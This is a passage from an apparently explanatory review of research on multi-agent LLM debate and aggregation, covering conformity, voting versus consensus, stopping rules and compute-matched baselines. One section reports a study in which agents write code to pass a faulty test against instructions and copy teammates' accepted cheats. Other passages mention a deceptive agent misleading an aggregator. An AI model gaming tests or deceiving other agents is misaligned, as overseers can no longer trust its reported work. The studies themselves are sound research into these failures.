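This pattern is what conformity would produce, but it could also arise without communication. Suppose half the questions are easy, so that each agent is right 90% of the time, and half are hard, so that each is right 30% of the time. Three agents answer, then answer again from scratch without reading anything. An agent that was right while both peers were wrong has a 67% chance of being wrong the second time, compared with 12% if both peers were right. The peers have no influence on this difference, which arises because lone right answers occur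 mostly on hard questions, where a second attempt is likely to fail. Between the two rounds, 38% of wrong answers become right and 25% of right answers become wrong, yet overall accuracy stays at 60%.

For this reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the rates with those of agents that answer again without reading their peers. Wynn and colleagues had no such group, but Bertalanič and Fortuna did, and they found that Qwen's loss rate on GSM-Hard was almost the same with and without peers. The fall in accuracy after debate in Wynn and colleagues' experiment is still real, since answering again from scratch would leave the average agent's accuracy unchanged. But the added text, the revision prompt or deference to peers could have caused it.

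Wynn and colleagues also tested whether a payoff would help, since people give less partisan answers to factual survey questions when they are paid for being correct. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that turned wrong, and in many cases the number rose. The instruction may have failed because it doesn't help an agent tell which argument is sound.

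### Majority pressure in logic puzzles

Arguments should matter most on problems where an agent can check each step. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses puzzles of this kind, in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents have to work out who is who from what the characters say.

In one puzzle with four characters and exactly one spy, the statements are:

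- Rachel: she and Violet share a role.
- Violet: Rachel's statement is true.
- Olivia: of Rachel and Violet, one is truthful and the other is lying.
- Peter: exactly one of two claims is true, namely that the number of knaves is even, and that an odd number of Rachel, Violet and Olivia are lying.

Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. Suppose an agent takes Violet for a knave instead. Her statement is then false, so Rachel is lying. Rachel and Violet therefore have different roles, which makes Rachel the spy. Olivia's statement is also false, so she is a knave, and Peter must be a knight or a knave. If he is a knight, both of his claims are true, which makes his statement false. If he is a knave, only the second claim is true, which makes his statement true. Both cases are impossible, so Violet can't be a knave. One agent could use this argument to correct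 any number of mistaken peers, each of whom could verify it.

The agents first assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its assignment for that character. A majority vote decided each role at the end, and GPT-5 was available to break ties. The three agents in the default team differed in ability and ran on GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues varied one factor at a time, such as the team's size, mix of models, order of discussion, number of passes and whether agents could see one another's confidence. They tested each configuration on 100 puzzles.

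Wu and colleagues found that the agents' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the team had the largest effects on success. Changing the order of discussion or showing confidence scores helped little. Pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct errors independently, though effective teams overturned a wrong consensus. Of the behaviours examined, judging arguments by their validity best predicted improvement.

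Agents gave way to majorities even on problems with checkable steps, but some teams followed a sound argument against the majority. Although valid reasoning was linked to improvement, the arguments may not have caused it, because stronger models both reason more soundly and are more likely to find the answer by themselves.

### How cheating spreads through a team

More recent models also copy one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, published in November 2026, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, most often OpenAI's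 gpt-5.6-luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could open a record showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that opened the record, 94% cheated when it contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

In one experiment, adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. Two further examples added only 4 and 8 points, respectively. Majority pressure would produce the opposite pattern, with a small effect from one peer and a larger one as more joined in.

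Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy a teammate's cheat. The first is that they treat its acceptance as permission. When the record said that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The second is that the record shows them how to cheat, because it contains working code for a test that no correct solution can pass. This would explain why cheats still spread after being rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

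Another comparison suggests that the source of the cheat matters less than its content. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A working example in the prompt was therefore enough to produce most of the copying, even without a peer.

The agents also responded to a reason not to cheat. In another team experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when nobody commented on the cheat. This fell to 18 when an honest teammate sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat made no difference. But the warning was much less effective once the system had approved the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if the record listed it as accepted.

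Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, although no code there was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid's results also concern breaking a rule, not getting a fact wrong, and an agent that copies a cheat may know what correct code looks like. The finding most relevant to ordinary debates is that a label such as "accepted" can outweigh a peer's sound objection.

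### Reasoning with the answer removed

Testing whether agents respond to reasons requires separating a peer's argument from the answer it supports. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on the science questions of GPQA and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. For each pairing of model and test, they randomly selected 50 saved debates in which the initial answers included both right and wrong ones. They changed only the peer messages, keeping the question, the agent, its first response and the set of candidate answers fixed.

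In the main test, they took a correct and an incorrect piece of reasoning from the saved debates, matched them in length, and deleted every stated answer and reference to an option. They then measured the log odds of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other answers. If the agent only counted its peers' answers, the two pieces of reasoning should have had the same effect, because neither stated an answer to count.

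The right answer was more likely after correct reasoning than after wrong reasoning in all four combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen, the difference in log odds was 4.59 on GPQA and 5.50 on MMLU-Redux. For OLMo, it was 2.01 on GPQA and 2.10 on MMLU-Redux. A difference of 2 means the odds are about seven times as high, and a difference of 4.59 means about 100 times. All four 95% intervals exclude zero.

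An agent may be able to guess which option a piece of reasoning supports even with the answer deleted. If it simply adopted that option, correct reasoning would raise the log odds of the right answer and wrong reasoning would lower them, which would produce the same kind of difference. Because the difference adds the help from correct reasoning to the harm from wrong reasoning, it would also be positive if right and wrong answers influenced the agent equally.

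Zhao and colleagues also compared these two effects, measuring each against a neutral message. The helpful effect was larger than the harmful one in all four combinations, by 1.39 to 6.84 in log odds, and all four 95% intervals exclude zero. This comes closer to showing that right answers influence agents more than wrong ones do, which the case for debate requires.

The published averages also imply that even wrong reasoning raised the log odds for Qwen on GPQA, by about 1.1 compared with a neutral message, while correct reasoning raised them by about 5.7. Relevant text may have prompted the model to think again, whatever the text concluded. That would make correct reasoning appear to help more than wrong reasoning harms, even if the model could not tell the two apart. With OLMo on the same test, wrong reasoning lowered the log odds by about 0.3. The intervals around these figures are too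 wide to support a firm finding, but they are a reason not to treat the difference between correct and wrong reasoning as a measure of how much damage a wrong peer does.

### How much an endorsement counts

Zhao and colleagues also compared a full argument with simple support. They gave agents one, two or three short messages backing the right answer and measured how far each number of messages shifted the model. When the agent had started with a wrong answer, one original peer response with correct reasoning was equivalent to a median of 2.2 short messages for Qwen and 1.9 for OLMo on GPQA. On MMLU-Redux, the median for both models was more than three messages, which was the most they tested. These results suggest how a lone correct agent could win against a small majority, although the peers in a real majority would also give reasons.

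Finally, the researchers had the agents write new answers after three messages. Each row of the table shows accuracy (%) on 50 questions. The neutral messages contained no evidence about any answer. In the last column, the supporting messages did not reveal which answer they supported.

| Model and test | Neutral messages | Three messages for the right answer | Same support, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
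| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 32 | 46 | 34 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | 38 | 42 | 32 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPQA | 30 | 86 | 30 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MMLU-Redux | 30 | 88 | 30 |

On average, accuracy rose from .325 to .655. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents use what they read to choose the truth, but the rise is at least as consistent with conformity. The messages were short statements of support, and they had no effect once the supported answer was withheld. The researchers also knew the right answer and made every message support it. Nobody can do this in a normal debate, where three peers may agree just as fully on a wrong answer.

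OLMo was less sensitive than Qwen to the quality of reasoning but far more sensitive to endorsements, which raised its accuracy by 56 and 58 points, compared with 14 and 4 points (seven questions and two) for Qwen. The prompt accounts for part of this difference. It asked agents to verify their previous answer against their peers' answers. With a plainer request to compare solutions, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 28% to 58%. Whether agents follow reasons or agreement therefore depends on both the model and the instructions, so a designer would need to measure the effects of reasoning and agreement in the system in question.

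### Giving confident answers more weight

If agents respond both to arguments and to agreement, a designer can try to make right answers more persuasive than wrong ones. One way is to have agents report their confidence, as in the method Zhu, Zhang and colleagues published in January 2026. In the linear model, as in their version of the count model, weighting answers by confidence shifts agents towards the right answer if they report more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. If they report more confidence in wrong answers, b becomes larger than a and accuracy falls.

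The method therefore needs calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Untrained models are usually far from calibrated. In *The Cost of Consensus*, all three small models were extremely overconfident in every configuration, and debate made their confidence an even poorer guide to which answers were right. Agents tended to follow the majority and to favour the most confident peer's response. That response also came first in the prompt, so its position may explain part of its influence.

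An agent that is confidently wrong can do particular harm. Wynn and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly stated a true answer and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer with high confidence. Misplaced confidence may also explain why showing confidence scores made little difference in Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, where models reported their scores without special training.

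Zhu and colleagues trained their models first so that they would not have to rely on untrained scores. However, as described earlier, training Llama to combine more varied answers without any scores worked about as well.

### Starting from more varied answers

Variety raises the chance that at least one agent has a right argument to offer but, unlike confidence, doesn't make that argument more convincing. In the linear model, a wrong agent recovers only if at least one peer is right, so no pull towards the truth can help if all agents start with the same wrong answer.

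Diversity was one of the two strongest influences on success in the logic puzzles, but adding a weaker model often hurt the teams that Wynn and colleagues tested. Those teams combined models of very different ability. On MMLU, a single GPT-4o-mini agent was right 82.6% of the time and a single Mistral agent 34.0%, so a large part of the variety in their answers consisted of wrong ones.

The type of question may also matter. Six of the ten teams gained from debate on GSM8K, where an agent can check the arithmetic, and none did on CommonsenseQA, where the choice often rests on which of several similar words fits best. One sample question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for, and the options include "wearing out" and "falling apart". A peer can hardly prove that one of these is right. But checkable steps don't guarantee success. Ministral had a 70% loss rate on GSM-Hard,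 although the agents there saw only shortened versions of their peers' reasoning.

Agents that make less similar errors also do not necessarily produce better output. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B in an exploratory test on 250 questions, the agents were less often right and wrong on the same questions, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 points. Variety gives agents a chance to correct each other, but they still need a way to recognise the right answer.

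### Training agents and checking their changes

Training can change what a model is able to recognise as well as what it tries to do. The failure of Wynn and colleagues' payoff instruction suggests that a prompt cannot do as much. *Learning from Self-Debate*, also from January 2026, trains a model on its own debates, aiming to make its private assessment of what it reads favour the right answer. In the linear model, successful training would raise a relative to b.

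A designer can also leave the agents as they are and have a verifier, such as a program that runs tests on code, check every change of answer before it takes effect. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that this multiplies the recovery rate by the share of correct changes the verifier accepts, and the loss rate by the share of wrong changes it accepts. If a verifier accepted every correct change and only 10% of the wrong ones, Ministral's loss rate on GSM-Hard would fall from 70% to 7%, and its threshold would rise from 0.13 to about 0.60. Qwen's threshold on MMLU-Hard would rise from 0.59 to 0.94.

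A verifier this reliable would also improve a vote or a single agent's revisions by rejecting wrong answers. Researchers therefore have to give the same verifier to the exchange and to the methods they compare it with to measure what the exchange adds.

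## How the final answer is taken, and when to start and stop

Most teams have no verifier, so a program must produce the output from the agents' responses alone. The method it uses can change the result even when the responses stay the same. Suppose three of five agents answer A with a confidence of 0.7, and the other two answer B with 0.95. A majority vote returns A. With ReConcile's weights, each vote for A counts 0.3 and each vote for B counts 0.8, so B wins by 1.6 to 0.9. A rule that requires unanimity sends the agents into another round, and a judge could pick either answer, depending on the arguments.

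### What each readout needs and what it can lose

| Readout | What it needs | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | Answers that a program can match | A right answer that only a minority gives |
| Required consensus | Agents that agree only when convinced, and a fallback if they never agree | Right answers that agents drop in order to agree |
| Confidence-weighted vote | Higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | A right answer that agents give hesitantly |
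| Judge that selects | A judge that can tell sound arguments from persuasive ones | A right majority answer that the judge overrules |
| Synthesis | A model that can combine responses without adding errors | A right answer that the model leaves out or blends with wrong ones |

A vote limits the harm one bad response can do. With a judge or a synthesis, one model's mistake decides the output. This is why a deceptive agent did so much damage in Mixture-of-Agents by misleading the final aggregator. But a judge or an aggregator can adopt an answer that only one agent gave, which a plain vote almost never does. Weighting votes by confidence can also favour a minority answer, though it added little in ReConcile.

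### Voting compared with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven decision rules using the same models and tasks. Three agents with different expert personas spoke in turn. Under the three consensus rules, each agent stated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the discussion ended when more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents agreed. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on one another's solutions. Depending on the rule, each agent cast one vote, ranked the solutions, divided points among them, or approved as many as it liked. A tie led to another round, up to a limit of five.

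The table shows the average score for each family of rules, excluding approval voting, and the score of a single agent reasoning step by step. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where they measure how many words an answer shares with the expected one.

| Test | One agent, Llama 3 8B | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | One agent, Llama 3 70B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
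|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

With the smaller model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tests (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA), but 13.2 points lower on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents have to accept the same statement, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. They recommend choosing the rule to suit the task.

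The evidence for that advice is weak. Two thirds of voting's advantage on reasoning comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries on which the 8B model failed to follow the prompt, both alone and under the consensus rules. The 70B model did follow the prompt, and with it consensus scored 1.3 points higher than voting. On StrategyQA, voting and consensus score about the same. The remaining reasoning test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage does not answer. Voting scored higher on the answerable questions and consensus on the unanswerable ones, so the consensus rules may just have made agents more likely to reply that there was no answer. Consensus's advantage on knowledge also shrinks to 0.7 points with the 70B model. On four of the six tests, a single 70B agent scored higher than both voting and consensus.

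Chance could account for some of the smaller differences. With three agents, two are enough to satisfy both the 50% and the 66% rule, so the two rules should give the same results, but their scores on StrategyQA differed by 3.5 points.

The comparison also varies the amount of discussion, since agents could reach consensus in the first round but could not vote until the third. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38. Kaesberg and colleagues tested the effect of extra rounds separately, using StrategyQA, the 8B model and one vote per agent. As the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten, accuracy fell slightly, apart from a jump at the tenth. The three compulsory rounds may therefore have lowered voting's accuracy in the main comparison. Increasing the number of agents from one to ten raised accuracy slightly.

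Kaesberg and colleagues found that giving agents a last chance to challenge the team's answer and propose a replacement did not improve scores either, and about 3% of answers on StrategyQA and SQuAD 2.0 got worse. Yet when the agents were shown a deliberately wrong answer written by another model, they challenged it about 75% of the time.

Approval voting failed because the agents approved too many solutions. On MMLU, 59% of the discussions that used it were still tied after the fifth round, at which point the program defaulted to the first agent's solution.

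Voting also worked better when agents answered more independently. In the default discussion, agents often only polished the first speaker's draft. Having every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points across the seven rules. Kaesberg and colleagues also tested the voting rules with agents that saw one another's solutions from the previous round but did not otherwise communicate, which raised accuracy by 7.4 points.

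### Answers that no program can match

A plain vote fails on open-ended text. If five agents each write a biography of the same person, the wording will differ, so each biography will get one vote even if all five agree on every fact.

A system can treat two texts as the same answer if their similarity exceeds a threshold. It can measure the overlap in wording, as DyLAN does for code, or convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. Both measures can mislead, since "take 5 mg a day" and "take 50 mg a day" are almost identical as text, and two correct programs may have few lines in common. A threshold may also fail to produce clear groups, because text A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, even though A and C are not similar enough to each other.

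Agents can also vote on the texts themselves. Kaesberg and colleagues' program numbers the solutions and asks each agent for the number of the best one, so it only has to count the votes. This works for any kind of text, but every agent has to judge the solutions. Kaesberg and colleagues found that answers that looked right but contained some false statements easily misled the voters.

Another option is to have a language model decide which answers agree. *TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a team of 15 agents that run on the same Gemini model but work differently. Some only reason in text, while others can also write and run code, search the web, or do both. At the end, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the responses and picks the answer most consistent with the rest. This suits short answers that agents can phrase in many ways, such as a formula or a name. For essays and advice,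 which may have no single answer to agree on, systems generally rely on a judge or a synthesis.

It is also hard to measure what a readout loses on open-ended text, because someone has to judge whether any of the responses was right. The analysis below therefore applies most directly to questions with definite answers.

### Where a gain over the vote comes from

Zhao and colleagues, in *When Debate Helps*, divide questions into three groups according to the agents' initial answers. On a share V of questions, a vote over those answers is right. On a share H, the recoverable headroom, the vote is wrong but some agent is right. On the remaining share N, no agent is right. The gain of any later output over the initial vote is then

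gain = H × R + N × I − V × D.

R is the chance that the output is right on a headroom question, I is the chance that it is right when no initial answer was, and D is the chance that it is wrong when the vote was right. These rates describe the team's output on a question, unlike the recovery and loss rates, which describe individual agents.

Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, the headroom is 12%, and no agent is right on the other 18%. If R is 0.5, I is 0.05 and D is 0.04, the team recovers 12 × 0.5 = 6 points from the headroom, gains 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 points on questions no agent had right, and loses 70 × 0.04 = 2.8 points on questions the vote had right. The net gain is 6 + 0.9 − 2.8 = 4.1 points.

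The same rates can produce a loss on an easier test, because the vote has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Suppose the vote is right on 90% of questions, at least one agent is right on another 4% (the headroom), and no agent is right on the remaining 6%. The team gains 2 points from the headroom and 0.3 from the questions no agent had right, but loses 3.6 from those the vote had right, so it ends up 1.3 points below the vote.

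The formula is true by definition, so it can predict a result only once the rates have been measured. Zhao and colleagues measured them for a team of four agents on 300 MMLU-Redux questions. The agents were copies of Qwen3-4B with small random changes to their weights, and a program had picked four whose answers complemented one another. The initial vote was right on 217 questions. On another 35, the vote was wrong but at least one agent was right. After five rounds of debate, the team got 16 of those 35 right, as well as 2 questions that no agent had solved at first, but it got 6 wrong that the initial vote had right. The net gain was 12 questions, or 4.0 percentage points.

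Picking agents that complement one another is meant to raise the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly. In five runs with each model, teams chosen this way scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than ordinary debating teams with Qwen3-4B, and 1.0 to 2.0 points higher with OLMo-3-7B.

Headroom helps only if the team can recover it. On 300 MATH problems, four OLMo teams started with headroom of 3.3 to 6.3 points, but all four finished less accurate than their initial vote. Across 20 combinations of Qwen team and test, more headroom went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.77). Part of this correlation arises because both measures subtract the initial vote's accuracy, so a vote that does badly by chance makes both headroom and gain look larger.

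### The same readout after every round

A debate that ends with a judge might owe its gain to the judge instead of to the exchange. To check this, Zhao and colleagues saved the answers from every round and applied one readout to each set: a majority vote, with a judge only for ties. The table shows averages for four teams of Qwen3-4B agents on five tests (%):

| Exchanges so far | Plain vote right | Vote with judge for ties right | Some agent right | Headroom | All agents agree |
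|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.09 | 76.45 | 83.99 | 7.90 | 66.49 |
| 1 | 78.09 | 77.99 | 85.32 | 7.23 | 72.13 |
| 2 | 78.32 | 78.34 | 82.20 | 3.88 | 86.14 |
| 3 | 78.35 | 78.52 | 80.56 | 2.21 | 91.71 |
| 4 | 78.10 | 78.12 | 79.58 | 1.48 | 94.30 |
| 5 | 78.20 | 78.22 | 79.26 | 1.06 | 95.81 |

The readout is right 76.45% of the time on the initial answers and 78.52% of the time after three exchanges. Because the readout is the same in both cases, the gain of about two points cannot come from the judge. Three quarters of that gain came from the first exchange, and the last two exchanges added nothing.

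This control leaves open two other explanations. Some of the gain may come from thinking again, since the agents wrote new answers in every round and no comparison group revised without seeing other agents' answers. The judge also saw only the 8.8% of questions on which the initial vote was tied. On the rest, the most common answer was taken, even if a minority answer was correct. A judge that compared the initial answers on every question might have recovered more of the headroom without any exchange.

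The table also shows that the team lost right answers. The first exchange raised the share of questions on which at least one agent was right from 84.0% to 85.3%, but the share then fell in every round, to 79.3%. Over the five exchanges, headroom shrank by 6.8 points, of which only 2.1 came from improvement in the vote. The other 4.7 points are the net share of questions on which the team went from having a right answer to having none, and a readout that only selects from the final answers cannot recover those answers.

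TUMIX lost right answers in a similar way with a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the average agent's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 32.4% over six rounds, counting the initial answers as the first. But the share of questions that at least one of the 15 agents answered correctly fell from 51.9% to 33.9%.

Once the agents agree, the method of choosing the final answer hardly matters. After five rounds of TUMIX, voting was right 71.9% of the time on average across three tests, compared with 71.6% for picking a random agent's answer. In early rounds, when answers still differed, voting and selection by a model both clearly beat a random choice. A designer who wants to benefit from a good judge therefore has to use it before the agents converge.

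### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, but this wastes computation on easy questions and gives agents more time to abandon right answers. DyLAN stops once more than two thirds of its agents agree. TUMIX instead has a language model read all the answers after each round and decide whether to continue, with instructions to continue if the answers differ at all in reasoning, wording or emphasis.

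Even with this cautious prompt, the model sometimes stopped too soon, so Chen and colleagues require at least two rounds (the initial answers and one exchange). Allowing the model to stop after the initial answers lowered accuracy.

They compared this method with a fixed limit of five rounds and with a rule that stops once the majority answer has stayed the same for two rounds in a row. The table shows accuracy (%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

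| Stopping rule | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 32.3 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Majority unchanged for two rounds | 32.4 | 87.7 | 96.7 |
| Five rounds | 32.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |

All three rules are about equally accurate. The GPQA set has 198 questions, so the largest difference there is between two and three questions. The model saves computation. Chen and colleagues report that it needed only 49% as many calls as the other two rules, including the calls that decide whether to stop, and about 46% as many tokens. The token saving is larger because later rounds have longer prompts. Part of the saving over the majority rule comes from that rule always needing an extra round to confirm that the majority has not changed.

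Hu and colleagues use a statistical test to detect when debate has stopped changing the results. After each round, a program counts how many of a team's seven agents are correct on each question. It fits a curve with two humps to these counts, because the agents tend to end up either all correct or all wrong. It then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare this curve with the previous round's.

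This statistic is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of questions fall below some level of accuracy after one round and 43% do after the next, and the difference is no larger at any other level, the statistic is 0.03. The debate stops when the statistic has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. In Hu and colleagues' tests, this happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than after all ten rounds.

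The test counts how many agents are correct across a whole set of questions, so it requires known answers. It can help a designer choose the number of rounds for a type of task, but it can't be used to decide when to stop on a new question. It also stopped later than necessary. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it ran for four to eight rounds, and a fixed limit of three was only 0.03 to 0.6 points less accurate on the six benchmarks.

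*SMoA* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adds two agents to Mixture-of-Agents for open-ended text, where neither counting matching answers nor Hu and colleagues' test is suitable. After each layer, a judge picks the best responses to pass on, and a moderator reads all the responses and signals whether to stop or continue. The moderator is prompted to consider how good the responses are, how far they agree, and how contentious the disagreement is.

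The main results are little evidence of the moderator's effect, because each system had only two layers and stopping early could skip very little. With Qwen2-72B as the main model, SMoA, ordinary Mixture-of-Agents and self-consistency all averaged 4.91 out of 5 when GPT-4o rated their replies to general requests. On a test of mathematics, tool use and programming, SMoA scored 24.6, Mixture-of-Agents 26.0 and self-consistency 27.7. SMoA used less computation than Mixture-of-Agents but did slightly worse on these tasks, which have checkable answers.

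### When to start an exchange

A system can save more by skipping the exchange on questions that don't need it. The simplest rule is to start an exchange only when the initial answers differ. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen agents all agreed at the start on 66.5% of questions. With three exchanges, four agents write 16 answers per question, including the initial ones. If they had exchanged answers only when they disagreed, the average would have been about eight.

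This trigger keeps all of the headroom, because a right agent and a wrong majority always disagree. It also protects right answers that all the agents share. But a team that agrees on a wrong answer never reconsiders it, and the two-thirds agreement rule has the same problem.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a trigger that needs only one initial answer. Its method, LASE, works as follows:

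1. One agent, the leader, answers the question alone.
2. A program looks at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its final answer. If the least probable token is below a threshold, or if the model was too undecided at any of these tokens, the program treats the answer as doubtful. Otherwise it outputs the answer.
3. If the answer is doubtful, another agent challenges it and the leader revises.
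4. If the new answer is still doubtful, a supporting agent responds and the leader revises again. The program can then call on an expert agent as a last step.

In LASE, the program checks the leader's answer again after each revision and stops as soon as the answer passes. The leader reads at most one peer at a time. LASE did better than majority voting and ordinary debate on every task tested, and used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

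The paper also gives a lower bound of u × ρ × δ on the gain in accuracy over the leader alone. Here u is the share of questions on which the leader is unsure, ρ is the chance that a consulted peer then gives a response pointing to the right answer, and δ is the least amount by which such a response raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, a peer points to the right answer on half of those, and each such response raises the leader's chance of being right by at least 20 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points.

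The bound assumes that the exchange does no harm on average when no peer has a good response. This assumption leaves out much of the damage that Zhao and colleagues' formula subtracts. AgentVerse's GPT-3.5 agents, which gave up right answers after mistaken criticism, show that it can fail. LASE does avoid one kind of damage by design, because no peer can persuade the leader to abandon an answer that passes the first check.

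Whether the trigger works depends on how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. If the leader is confidently wrong, LASE never consults a peer. The paper reports evidence that the leader was right more often when it was more certain. Chen and colleagues tested a related confidence measure in TUMIX. Using it to choose among answers made no significant difference, and using it to decide when to stop gave worse results. But they averaged the probabilities over the whole response, while LASE checks only the final answer and its least certain token.

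## What comparisons at equal cost and with divided information show

A team of five agents that each answer a question three times makes 15 calls to the model, so if it beats one short answer, that is weak evidence that communication helped. To measure the effect of communication, researchers have to compare the team with a method that uses as much compute but no communication.

### Choosing a baseline

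In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi set out rules for such comparisons under the name PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation). They sort baselines into four categories:

- **Category A** is a single greedy answer, for which the model always takes the most probable token.
- **Category B** is a set of independent samples, usually with a vote over them, whose cost may differ from the team's.
- **Category C** is a baseline with the same limit as the team on a named resource, such as thinking tokens or calls.
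- **Category D** is a curve of accuracy against cost, which shows how well the baseline does at the team's level of spending.

Researchers also record six resources: thinking tokens, all tokens read and written, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. No comparison can equalise all six. For instance, agents that write in parallel can finish sooner than one agent that writes the same amount. Researchers therefore have to choose before they see the results which resources to match.

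The team and the baseline need not use exactly the same amount of the chosen resource. We can credit the team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much as the team did. A baseline that does as well while using no more is enough to rule out a gain. A vote over a debate's initial answers never uses more than the debate, because the debate has to produce those answers anyway. Choi and colleagues' vote therefore counts as evidence against debate, even though it used less of the resource.

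### How many samples a debate costs

A debate can cost far more than its number of answers suggests, because agents also have to read. Suppose one sample takes c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. K agents over T rounds, with the initial answers as the first round, make KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ) tokens before anyone reads a peer. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, every agent also reads K − 1 answers of ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of independent samples that the same tokens would buy:

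k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

Here r is the answer's share of one sample's tokens. For five agents, T = 3 and r = 0.6, the result is 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.6 = 39, so a fair vote would use 39 samples instead of five or 15. If agents reread the responses from all earlier rounds, the figure rises to 60. The formula tends to give a slightly low figure because it leaves out each agent's own previous answer, which many debate prompts include.

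In an older comparison, Huang and colleagues matched a debate among three agents with a vote over nine samples, so both methods used the same number of responses. The vote won with nine samples, and the same formula with r = 0.6 shows that equal tokens would have allowed it about 16.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these categories to nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a greedy answer and a sampled baseline, giving 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline.

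Under the audit's main assumption about how much the two systems' errors overlap, only 15 of the 53 wins had exceeded what sampling error could explain, even before the baseline changed. The other 70 wins remained after the baseline changed, but a sampled baseline may still have cost less than the team.

Across all comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The gap was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 points against matched ones, though the matched comparisons came from only two studies.

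These averages describe only the chosen studies and can't show how often exchange helps in general. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about multi-agent systems, and one study contributed 180 of the 516 configurations. Results also seem to depend on who runs the test. One method beat its designers' own baselines by 8.9 points but fell 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

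### A debate against an equally expensive vote

In the MMLU-Pro experiment described earlier, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also measured token use directly. Each debate among the five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had three rounds, including the initial answers, and used an average of 19,571 tokens, about as many as 22 samples. That is fewer than the 39 samples in the worked example, but the formula gives a number close to 22 if r is about 0.2.

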